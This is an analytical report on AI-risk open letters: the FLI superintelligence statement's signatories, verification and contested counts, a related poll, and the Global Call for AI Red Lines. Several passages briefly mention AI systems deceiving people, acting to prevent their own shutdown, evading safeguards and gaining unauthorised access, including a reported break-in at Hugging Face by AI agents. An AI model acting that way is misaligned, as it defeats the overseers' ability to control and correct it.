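The step from 4 to 5 is much weaker, because people on opposite political sides can share a motive unrelated to party. Distrust of large technology companies is an obvious candidate, since it is common among populist conservatives and progressives. Someone could sign mainly to oppose those companies, without having thought much about whether anyone could control superintelligence.

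Judging by their own explanations, the signatories had very different reasons for signing. Stuart Russell's comment is about extinction. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. Bannon, according to Axios, had been warning his audience for more than a year about AI destroying jobs. Acemoğlu had been sceptical of the whole topic four months before the launch. He told Salon, in *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025), that talk of superintelligence gives AI companies "a boost", especially in raising money. That view is consistent with wanting a prohibition, but he presumably didn't sign for the same reasons as Hinton.

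Gordon-Levitt may have meant something different from FLI by "superintelligence". In his comment, he complains about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves advertisements, and adds that this is what technology companies mean by "Superintelligence". A company could build a manipulative chatbot for children without coming close to superintelligence as FLI defines it.

When signatories oppose superintelligence for different reasons, such as job losses and extinction, the case for a prohibition can survive even if one reason turns out to be wrong. But fewer people then support each reason than support the prohibition itself. The signatories could also disagree later about whether to end the prohibition. Somebody worried only about safety should accept superintelligence once scientists agree that it is safe, while somebody who thinks it immoral might never accept it.

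Another problem is that FLI chose whom to approach, and an organiser who approaches enough people can assemble a politically mixed group for many short statements. If only 5% of prominent conservatives would sign a particular text, and each decided independently, an organiser who asked fifty would have a 92% chance of getting at least one signature. FLI got several, which is more impressive, but it is hard to say how much more without knowing how many refused. The statement's minimal wording also made a mixed group easier to find.

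Finally, a broad range of signatories can't replace expertise. The public figures mostly aren't offering an independent judgement about whether superintelligence is controllable. One of them, Mark Beall, comments that when AI researchers warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen". That is a sensible reason to sign, but his signature then adds little to the researchers' judgement, because if they are wrong, he probably is too.

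The argument works best as a reply to people who dismiss concern about superintelligence as a left-wing or right-wing cause. A politically mixed list may also affect how partisan readers respond, which researchers can test by experiment.

A mixed coalition can be politically useful even if it proves nothing about AI. Weingarten, explaining the Pro-Human Declaration to Nguyen, said that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined it. Whether the members share a reason hardly matters for that purpose, as long as they keep supporting the same demand.

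### Is the demand too vague?

Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the demand was too vague to be useful. He made his argument most fully in a podcast debate with Tegmark, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A ban would require a law that defined superintelligence, and Ball expected that any workable definition would also cover systems he wanted to exist. He imagined one that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning, and was speeding up science. He thought such a system would probably arrive by about 2030 without posing the dangers that Tegmark feared. In practice, he said, legislators would ban whichever future version of GPT seemed too frightening.

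On the statement's first condition, Ball also argued that scientists can't establish whether superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it and test them under constraints. Under a ban, he said, only a specially authorised group could do this. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel", which could itself be dangerous.

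Tegmark replied that the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. The government would specify unacceptable harms, and companies would have to satisfy independent experts that their systems wouldn't cause them. He compared this with drug regulation. After thalidomide caused birth defects, the sensible response was to require companies to measure side effects in general, rather than to ban medicines that cause those particular defects. Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he was drawing on how governments regulate other technologies.

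This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but it differs from what the statement calls for. Drug regulators generally decide whether a company may sell a medicine it has already developed and tested, while the statement calls for a prohibition on development. Someone who signed because they didn't want anyone to build superintelligence might be unhappy with a system that mainly controls its release. Ball's worry about who would do the safety research applies much more to the prohibition than to the licences.

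Other supporters defended the vagueness itself. In Mowshowitz's summary, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish a shared goal and then work out specific plans. Tegmark made a similar point, saying that people were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He also said that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said never to build superintelligence, because his concern was with the "until proven safe" part. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement. He had assumed that the conditions were a compromise to make the text more appealing to people like Ball.

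Ball is right that the list can't show support for any particular law. But at least some signatories knew this when they signed. The host of Cognitive Revolution signed, though he accepted that it wouldn't be easy to turn the statement into effective policy. Like Lin at Asilomar, he seems to have treated signing as support for a general direction.

### Present harms and missing executives

Maggie Harrison Dupré objected in Futurism that AI doesn't have to become superintelligent to cause serious harm (*Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*). She pointed to misinformation, sexual images made without consent, and chatbot users who had suffered mental health crises. The statement neither mentions nor denies these harms, and Gordon-Levitt evidently signed with some of them in mind. A longer text might have lost signatories, but FLI's later declaration suggests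 that present harms weren't a serious obstacle to a broad coalition. The declaration covers the wellbeing of children and families, and at least 94% of the people at the New Orleans meeting approved each of its positions, though FLI had chosen the attendees.

Harrison Dupré also listed prominent people who hadn't signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk, who had signed FLI's 2023 pause letter. Given Tegmark's remark about writing to the chief executives, at least some of them probably refused or didn't reply. Tegmark told CBS News that he sympathised with the executives, who felt an "irresistible pressure" to keep up with their competitors, and that he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

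The wording was a large part of why Altman and Amodei did not sign. Both had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called the risk of extinction a priority but did not ask anyone to stop anything. FLI was asking them to give up a product they were trying to build. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Signing would not necessarily have meant that they intended to stop, either, since Musk was founding his own AI company at about the time he signed the pause letter.

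Some people in the AI industry also signed. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter lists Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, and Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of the researchers was Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. His signature is unusually informative because he understands the technology and was publicly opposing his employer's goal.

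According to Gizmodo, FLI's website for the statement also includes comments from Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Musk and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, none of whom signed. Their warnings are relevant evidence, arguably better than a celebrity's signature. But they appear with a list of supporters, so a hurried visitor could easily mistake the people quoted for signatories.

### Whether it is a ban

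Stuart Russell's comment is a reply to people who find the request too extreme. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote. He called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could cause human extinction.

That is a reasonable reading of the first condition. A rule that stops companies from building something until they can show it is safe is a common kind of safety requirement, even if meeting it takes decades. But FLI presented the request as a ban. Its newsletter announced that people had signed "to Ban the Development of Superintelligence", and Tegmark said in the launch release that experts "want to ban it".

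Russell's description also leaves out the second condition, public buy-in, which isn't a safety measure. Even if every scientist agreed that a company could build superintelligence safely, the prohibition would remain in force until the public also supported building it.

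## Opening the form to the public and counting signatures

The well-known names at the top of the Statement on Superintelligence are a tiny fraction of its signatories. Nearly everyone else signed after the launch, through web forms open to anyone. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and tens of thousands of little-known signatories in the same total.

### How a signature reaches the list

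When a member of the public signs the statement through its web page, the Future of Life Institute's published rules require email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of the "data vetting team". Email verification shows that the signer controls the address on the form. This stops a prankster from using someone else's address, but not from opening a new account in that person's name. The duplicate filter should catch anyone who signs twice, at least with the same address. A staff reviewer can remove joke entries that the spam filter misses.

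A little-known member of the public who signs probably won't get the "verified" mark, which requires direct contact or a public declaration. Focusing checks on prominent signatories is a sensible use of staff time, because hardly anyone would impersonate an unknown signatory, while a fake signature from Prince Harry would embarrass the Future of Life Institute.

FLI didn't at first hold back new names on its 2023 pause letter for checking. The list soon included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who hadn't signed. LeCun heard about the mistake before FLI tightened its checks.

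The checks FLI applied to the superintelligence statement are harder to establish, because the rules appear beside the signatories of other FLI letters and don't mention this statement. But they cover "all published signatures", so they very probably apply to the names FLI collected through its own form.

FLI doesn't say whether it counts a signature before or after the review, so the total may include signatures that haven't been reviewed. The statement gained roughly 6,000 signatures a day in its first ten days. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each would have needed about 17 hours a day, so either several people shared the work, or reviewers checked most names very quickly, or the total included names they hadn't yet reviewed.

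### Signing through Ekō

The teacher could also sign Ekō's parallel petition. The forum user plex guessed that Ekō checked signers less strictly and thought it protected their privacy better. A commenter on the same post recommended a separate version for people who wanted their names to be public. These are users' impressions, not Ekō's own account.

Ekō's form for a later FLI document, the *Pro Human Declaration*, asks only for an email address, a full name and a country. If the superintelligence form was similar, Ekō couldn't tell a teacher from a professor of machine learning, and FLI couldn't have sorted those signatures by occupation.

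Signing privately appeals to people who work at AI companies and don't want their employers to know. But readers can't tell when a private signature comes from an expert, so it only adds one to the total, like anyone else's.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't say whether anyone checked Ekō's 5,000 signatures against the rest of the total, so people who signed both petitions may be counted twice. The possible error is fairly small, because 66,390 of the 71,390 signatures would remain even if all 5,000 people had also used FLI's form.

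### From 700 names to 65,000

Signature counts in launch-day news reports depended on when the journalist checked. AFP reported more than 700 signatories and The Daily Beast more than 2,000, while an FLI post at 6:10 PM that day gave a count of more than 15,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. FLI's October newsletter gave it as "over 65,000" in the headline and "almost 65,000" in the text.

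The table shows how quickly the launch list became a small part of the total. The launch list is assumed to have had 800 names, a high estimate based on AFP's "more than 700".

| Date | Signatures | Source | Launch list's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | more than 700 | AFP | nearly all |
| 22 October, later count | more than 2,000 | The Daily Beast | under 40% |
| 22 October, 6:10 PM | more than 15,000 | FLI post | about 5% |
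| By 27 October | 32,214 | thezvi | 2.5% |
| Late October | more than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety | under 1.6% |
| End of October | almost 65,000 | FLI newsletter | 1.2% |
| April 2026 | 70,008 | Statement's page | 1.1% |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Statement's page | 1.1% |

About nine tenths of the signatures on the statement's page in July 2026 had arrived by the end of October 2025. The total therefore mostly reflects how many people signed during ten days of heavy publicity, and is a much weaker measure of whether support grew or shrank after that.

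The fall to 1.2% is also easy to misread. If 400 of the 800 people on the launch list had been AI experts and nobody who signed later was, experts would have gone from half of the signatories to 0.6% without any of them changing their mind. A critic could truthfully say that over 99% of the signatories weren't experts, and a supporter that 65,000 people, including leading experts, had signed, but it would be more useful to tell readers that 400 experts had signed.

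Some experts and prominent people did join later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertised five Nobel laureates when it launched the superintelligence statement, and by the end of October the statement had eight. FLI's newsletter also highlighted Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and seven former members of Congress. The launch list therefore understates the number of notable signatories, and the total signature count doesn't show how many joined later. FLI's separate counts for the Asilomar principles show that researchers kept signing for years. To learn the same about the superintelligence statement, a reader would have to go through the names one by one, and the private signatures would still be missing.

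The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also asked supporters to recruit others. Its *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* offers ready-made social media posts, most of which invite people to join the call for a ban. Some invite readers to join "top AI experts, scientists, leaders & creatives", and one features Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Others state that most of the public already agrees.

This is normal campaigning, but it makes the later signatures even less independent of the famous ones. The posts also spread mainly among people who follow someone already concerned about AI, so the signatories are unrepresentative of the public.

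### FLI's totals don't match

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has shown much larger signature counts for the superintelligence statement on other pages than on the statement's own page. Its pages for other open letters list the statement as related reading, with a count beside it. One FLI page, online by February 2026, showed 134,015 signatures and still showed that number in June. An April copy of one of FLI's letters pages showed 106,385. The statement's own page showed 70,008 that April and 71,390 in July.

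The 134,015 figure appeared months before the smaller ones, so later signing doesn't explain why it is larger. The 5,000 signatures from Ekō would account for only a small part of the 62,625 difference. The larger figure might include signatures that the smaller one leaves out, or it might be a mistake. FLI has published nothing that settles which.

The latest figure from the statement's own page, 71,390, is safer to cite because FLI at least says there that it includes Ekō's signatures. The count had included them since the first weeks. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Manifold bet on how high the count would go in *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween*, which defined it as the number at the top of the page, "including the Eko petition". The market settled on the range from 30,000 to 99,999.

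FLI's larger total is nearly twice its smaller one, so two journalists could cite FLI and report different levels of public support.

### What 2,000 answers can show

Three days before the launch, FLI also published a national poll, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a sample of 2,000 US adults, selected at random and interviewed online through text messages and a survey panel. The firm weighted the answers to match the national population and gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

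Before answering the questions about superhuman AI, respondents read a description of systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the statement's definition of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. The poll therefore measures what people think after a short briefing, and many may not have had an opinion beforehand.

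The 64% in FLI's press release is a strong result, but it doesn't show that 64% of Americans would sign the statement. It includes 30% who wanted nobody to build superhuman AI at all, which goes further than the statement. The other 34% would accept it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Hardin's press release describes this condition as "scientific agreement", but Bryson Gillette's summary of that answer doesn't mention scientists.

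The 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development is harder to interpret, because respondents rated several approaches separately and could support all of them. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. Some may have meant that development should stop now and continue slowly later. Others were probably agreeing with anything that sounded cautious. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% also supported unrestricted development.

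Unlike the signature count, the poll still estimates a share of a definite population. If 64% of the more than 260 million adults in the United States agree with the cautious position, that is about 166 million people, or over 2,000 for every signature on the statement's page, even if every signatory were American. Twice as many signatures would not show that twice as many people agreed, because the increase might only be due to a popular YouTuber making a video about the statement.

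Signatures are better evidence than survey answers that people care about an issue. A survey respondent answers because an interviewer asked, and can forget the subject soon afterwards. Someone who finds the form, gives their name and confirms an email address cares at least a little, and those who let FLI publish their names also accept some risk of criticism. The 71,390 signatures are therefore decent evidence that a fairly large group feels strongly enough to act.

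Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a score out of 16 for recognising what AI could already do. Among those with high scores, 72% rejected developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. Learning about AI may make people more cautious, but the scoring may also have produced part of the difference. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to say that it can do these things.

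People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge were more favourable to development, as were daily AI users. It isn't obvious which group FLI should call informed, and a single signature total doesn't show how many signatories belong to each.

### Do 95% of Americans reject a race?

Max Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone except the 5% whom FLI described as supporting the status quo, but who actually chose development "as quickly as possible".

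Another answer, development through normal business processes, also favoured going ahead. Bryson Gillette counted people who chose either answer as "bought in". For superhuman AI, 16% were bought in, so about 11% must have chosen normal business processes. The answers were roughly as follows:

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
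| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Not in any of these groups | about 4% |

Tegmark can reach 95% only by counting everyone except the people in the fifth row. That includes the ambiguous 16%, the 4% who don't fit anywhere, and the 11% who were content with normal business processes, even though those processes include companies competing to release products, which could easily amount to a race.

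Most people who hear that 95% "don't want" a race will think that 95% are against it. Tegmark's claim could still be literally true, because people with no opinion don't want a race, but they don't want a pause either. By the same reasoning, his opponents could say that 36% of Americans don't want safety confirmed first.

Tegmark also makes the point more carefully in The Blaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, where he says that "less than 5%" of Americans actually want a race. This version counts only supporters, not the undecided, though "about 5%" would have been more accurate and the poll didn't use the word "race". The 64% figure would have been enough to make his point, since it is a clear majority and four times the share who were bought in.

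### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The statement requires scientific consensus and public buy-in before the prohibition is lifted. These two conditions roughly match its two kinds of signatory, scientists and members of the public, so a reader could easily take the list of signatures as a measure of progress toward both.

The signing form can't measure whether scientists think superintelligence is safe or whether the public is ready to accept it, partly because people can only sign to support a prohibition. The expert signatures do show that scientists aren't unanimous, but a broad consensus can exist despite some dissent, even from scientists as distinguished as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. To find out whether one exists, somebody would have to decide which scientists count and then ask a representative sample of them, including those who would never sign an FLI letter.

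The public signatures have the same problem, and the total is also slow to reflect changes of mind. If half of the signatories came to welcome superintelligence next year, few would ask FLI to remove their names, so the total would barely fall and might well rise as new people signed. A pollster can detect a shift in either direction by asking the same questions again.

FLI's poll comes much closer to testing the second condition, and its categories use the same phrase. In October 2025, 16% of Americans were bought in, so strong public buy-in clearly didn't exist in the United States. The poll can't show when it would exist, because FLI hasn't said how much support counts as "strong" or whether people outside the United States also have to agree.

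The answers suggest that buy-in would depend heavily on the scientists. The 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first might accept superhuman AI once scientists confirmed it was safe. Adding them to the 16% who already accept it would make half the population, and winning over everyone except the people who said "never" would bring support to about 70%. Nobody asked the signatories whether FLI would consider that strong enough, with 30% still opposed on principle, so they haven't agreed on an answer.

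## Admitting only signers of standing: the Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was meant to get governments to negotiate with each other, so its organisers recruited people diplomats might listen to, such as former presidents, Nobel laureates and former UN officials, along with AI scientists. They never tried to collect a large number of signatures from the public.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), wrote the first drafts in February 2025, and The Future Society joined him as a partner in July. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' acknowledgements, colleagues also ran a survey comparing policy measures, in which red lines had the most support. So the request itself suited a broad coalition before anyone had refined the wording. Many outsiders, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then commented on drafts.

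Two team members identified key signatories, and others approached policymakers, civil society groups and AI companies. One colleague focused on Italians, and at least six Italian politicians and scientists now appear on the site, including the former prime minister Enrico Letta and the physicist Giorgio Parisi. The list therefore partly reflects who the team could reach. Some signers also recruited others, among them Ian Goodfellow at Google DeepMind.

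Another team member pitched the UN announcement of 22 September to Maria Ressa, and Yoshua Bengio presented the call to the Security Council.

### What the signers asked for

The text warns of dangers including engineered pandemics, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment, and says that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder to exert in the coming years. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

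The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* doesn't say what the red lines should be. Its website suggests some, such as never letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and never building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. But the organisers don't endorse any particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The signatures therefore show only that the signers agree there should be limits, not which limits they want.

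An explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on how the systems themselves behave. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance, for example, binds police forces that might want to do it, while a limit on behaviour binds developers, who would have to show in advance that a system will never cross the line, even if a user tells it to. The explainer concludes that for current language models "probably they cannot".

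On that reading, an agreement might keep today's chatbots off the market. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the call but presumably didn't mean to endorse that. He could have had a much milder agreement in mind, since the text says red lines should build on companies' voluntary commitments. Under such an agreement, governments could take the danger thresholds companies have already set for themselves, make them consistent and enforce them.

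The demand for enforcement is the strictest part of the text. In the forum discussion of the call, a reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provisions for verification. One of the organisers replied that this history was why they had asked for verification and enforcement. They evidently kept at least some content that a cautious politician might dislike.

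### Who may sign

The signing form has one version for individuals and another for organisations, and invites only those "of significant standing or achievement". Staff review every submission before publishing it and send a confirmation email, which can take up to 48 hours. The organisers don't define "significant standing" or publish how many people they turn away.

The form may have been less explicit at the launch. The OECD explainer invited any interested reader to join the campaign through the website and mentioned no standard for signers. In the forum discussion, one reader reported signing with an institutional email address and job title. So people the organisers hadn't approached could apply from early on.

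There is no evidence that the general public could ever sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its launch press release described the signers as "prominent individuals", and in July 2026 its site offered no separate petition for everyone else. The list would probably be much longer if the form had once been open to all.

The call is therefore a hybrid statement only in a limited sense, because its wider group of signers also has some standing. It is closer to Bertrand Russell's invited list of 1955 than to FLI's petition, except that people can apply without an invitation.

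| | At launch, September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | more than 200 | more than 300 |
| Organisations | 70 | more than 90 |
| Former heads of state and ministers | 9 | 11 |

The number of individuals who signed the Red Lines call grew by about half in ten months, while FLI's superintelligence statement went from about 700 signatures to almost 65,000 in ten days. The Red Lines organisers excluded nearly everyone who might have signed, so the difference doesn't show that FLI's request was more popular. In July 2026, the original signers still made up about two thirds of the Red Lines list, while FLI's original signers made up about 1% of its list. The names on the Red Lines list therefore still give roughly the same impression as a report that more than 300 prominent figures signed.

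The organisers seem to have applied their standard less strictly to organisations. The list includes the Center for AI Safety, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, but also university AI safety clubs and a digital marketing agency. It is hard to think of a demanding standard that all of them would meet. One organisation, the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication, appears twice, but the site's figure of "90+" is still correct because the list has about 100 different names.

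### Portraits, titles and prizes

The site shows at least 65 of the individual signers with a portrait, their prizes and their positions. The economist Joseph Stiglitz comes first, followed by Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and then Ressa. Geoffrey Hinton is eighth and Bengio ninth. FLI put three AI scientists at the top of its list, while the Red Lines organisers put laureates and former heads of state there, which makes sense for a campaign aimed at governments. The organisers put themselves last, labelled as organisers. Organisations are listed separately further down, with their names and logos.

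The labels are more informative than the totals. They distinguish a "Nobel Laureate in Economics" from a "Nobel Laureate in Physics", so a reader can see that Stiglitz won for economics. The top of the page gives a combined count of "15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients". Fifteen of the people with portraits have a label mentioning one of these prizes, three of them through an organisation that won the peace prize. Ahmet Üzümcü accepted the prize for the chemical weapons watchdog he directed, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini worked on the UN's climate panel.

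Only three of the fifteen recipients, Hinton, Bengio and John Hopfield, won for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Some of the others' work is also relevant. Joseph Sifakis, for example, won the Turing Award for methods of checking that computer systems behave as specified, which should help anyone trying to design verifiable red lines.

The organisers don't sort signers into categories, but on a generous count about a third of the people with portraits are AI researchers. They include several who work at companies that an agreement would regulate, such as Pachocki, Goodfellow and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. They probably found this call easier to sign than FLI's statement, because rules that apply to every company wouldn't put their own employer at a disadvantage, and the text doesn't ask anyone to stop building more capable AI.

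Journalists misdescribed the list even though it excluded the public. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) referred to "more than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates, and other industry experts", although the press release counted only nine former heads of state or ministers. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* used an AFP report that described the signers more accurately, as technology veterans, politicians and Nobel Prize winners, but the headline mentioned only the scientists.

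### Leaving out "extinction"

The organisers hesitated for some time before leaving out the word "extinction", which they feared would put off most heads of state and organisations. They had some basis for this, having tried out drafts on early signers and advisers, but nobody can check it without knowing who would have signed a version that included the word. Hinton, Bengio and Sam Altman had all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so the word didn't put off everyone.

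Several readers were disappointed, and one asked whether leaving superintelligence out of the example red lines would add to the impression that it wasn't a serious subject. This is a good objection. FLI wanted its signers to show other people that they could voice their fears openly. If a former president will sign only a text that avoids the word "extinction", other politicians can't learn from the signature that the word is safe to use, and they may even conclude that it isn't.

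The organiser replied that losing meaningful human control comes before most of the worst scenarios, including extinction, so governments that prevent the loss of control prevent what would follow from it. The phrase also covers outcomes that "extinction" leaves out, such as a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently make the important decisions. Another reader added that extinction is more speculative than loss of control and tends to make people think of science fiction.

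This defence works better for the policy than for the message, and it depends on choosing red lines that stop the precursor. The organiser pointed to the suggested line against AI systems that improve themselves, but that line prohibits self-improvement only "without explicit human authorization". The reader who had asked about superintelligence replied that a person could approve each of the AI's decisions as a formality, which might hardly slow the process down. A signer who feared extinction could then see governments adopt the red line without preventing that outcome.

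A year later, CeSIA and The Future Society made a more specific demand with AI Safety Connect, a group that brings diplomats and AI researchers together. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves itself, until it can be done safely. Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it, and none of the individuals was a former head of state or Nobel laureate. This fits the idea that more specific wording attracts fewer famous signers, but the evidence is weak because the organisers had spent months recruiting for the first call and may have made far less effort for the second.

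### Standing, expertise and a public mandate

The best reason for restricting the list is that its signers suit its audience. Csaba Kőrösi presided over the UN General Assembly, Mary Robinson was the UN's human rights chief, and Brando Benifei helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. They know how governments reach agreements, and officials are likely to agree to talk to them. The organisers report that in the six months after the launch they held six workshops in five countries and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. The signers may have helped them gain this access, though CeSIA and The Future Society already advised governments and might have gained it anyway.

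The organisers also say that the same six areas of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, "surfaced independently" at every workshop. "Independently" is too strong, because the organisers ran the campaign behind the workshops, and all six areas had already appeared in some form in the call or among the examples they gave journalists at the launch.

A small list is also easier to check. The staff published about three new entries a week between September 2025 and July 2026, while FLI at first received thousands of signatures a day. One supporter in the forum discussion liked the focus on high-profile people because it seemed to limit mistakes, and worried that a mass movement for AI safety would be harder to control.

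But standing is a poor substitute for expertise. A former finance minister easily qualifies, while a doctoral student who tests AI systems for dangerous abilities every day might not. To write the "clear and verifiable" red lines the call demands, governments need someone who knows which behaviours a developer can reliably prevent.

The other drawback is the lack of a public mandate. A critic in the discussion, who distrusted the UN, argued that change had to come "from the streets and the homes". Diplomats may not care much about a public mandate during negotiations, but legislators who have to ratify a treaty probably will. According to the OECD explainer, thousands of citizens and experts had called for red lines in a consultation before the 2025 AI summit in Paris. That consultation is better evidence of public interest than the signature list, although its respondents were also self-selected.

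The restriction was probably the right choice for persuading diplomats. The organisers could have added a public petition as long as they counted its signatures separately.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments had not agreed on international red lines by early December 2026, with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

The organisers had suggested that states could endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva could define a fuller set in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite treaty negotiations, or a group of willing states could launch them. This was already less than the call's text demands, which is agreement on enforceable limits.

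In late 2025 CeSIA tried to raise at least $150,000 for this work through a crowdfunding appeal, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*. Nine days before it closed, the appeal had raised nothing. The organisers held a workshop during the Indian summit, but their own account of their progress mentions no red lines that states endorsed there.

Two UN officials were more receptive, though neither can make states agree to anything. At the Geneva dialogue, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appealed for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

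The largest step by national leaders came on 21 September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy their most advanced models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and common standards. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Convening states when a system crosses a threshold is much weaker than prohibiting the crossing, but these were mostly serving leaders, who can commit their governments, unlike the former presidents on the Red Lines list.

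The original list has 22 people but represents 20 countries, because two of them are Finland's president and prime minister and another heads the European Commission. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, put the number of countries at 22. More leaders joined within days, and AI Safety Connect counted over 27. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

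Their absence matters because the most powerful models come from those two countries. Semafor wrote at the launch that neither was likely to slow down to enact red lines. On 23 September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had also rejected global governance of AI there a year earlier, days after Ressa's announcement. The United States and China did, however, make a narrow deal on AI incidents.

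On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

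There is little evidence that the Red Lines call led to any of this activity. The September text doesn't mention the call. It refers to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July is a more obvious reason for leaders to act. The Paris declaration doesn't include the call among the earlier efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. Some of the same people were involved, since AI Safety Connect and Bengio's organisation LawZero both signed in Paris. They may have influenced the governments in private, but they might have done so without the call.

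On 24 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if they meet his deadline, the framework will arrive almost eleven months after the date in the Red Lines call, and it may not include any prohibitions.

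## How other AI statements arrange and label their signers

The Asilomar organisers listed researchers separately from other signers, and the Red Lines organisers admit only prominent people. Other organisers have labelled each name, printed job titles, linked signers to research profiles, or listed organisations and YouTubers first. Some of the information these designs give readers has little to do with expertise.

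### One open list and one labelled list

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted researchers separately in 2015 and 2017, but it put everyone on one list for its pause letter of March 2023. The best-known signers included the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people signed. Some early signatures were false, including Yann LeCun's.

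The Future of Life Institute puts a "verified" mark beside some names, but the mark concerns only identity. So anyone who wanted to count the AI researchers who supported a pause would have had to sort 30,000 names by hand.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) put all the signers of its Statement on AI Risk on one list and labelled each as "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The first fifty names mix 29 AI scientists with 21 others. With these labels, Bill Gates could appear near the top without being mistaken for a scientist, whereas at Asilomar he would have been on the lower list.

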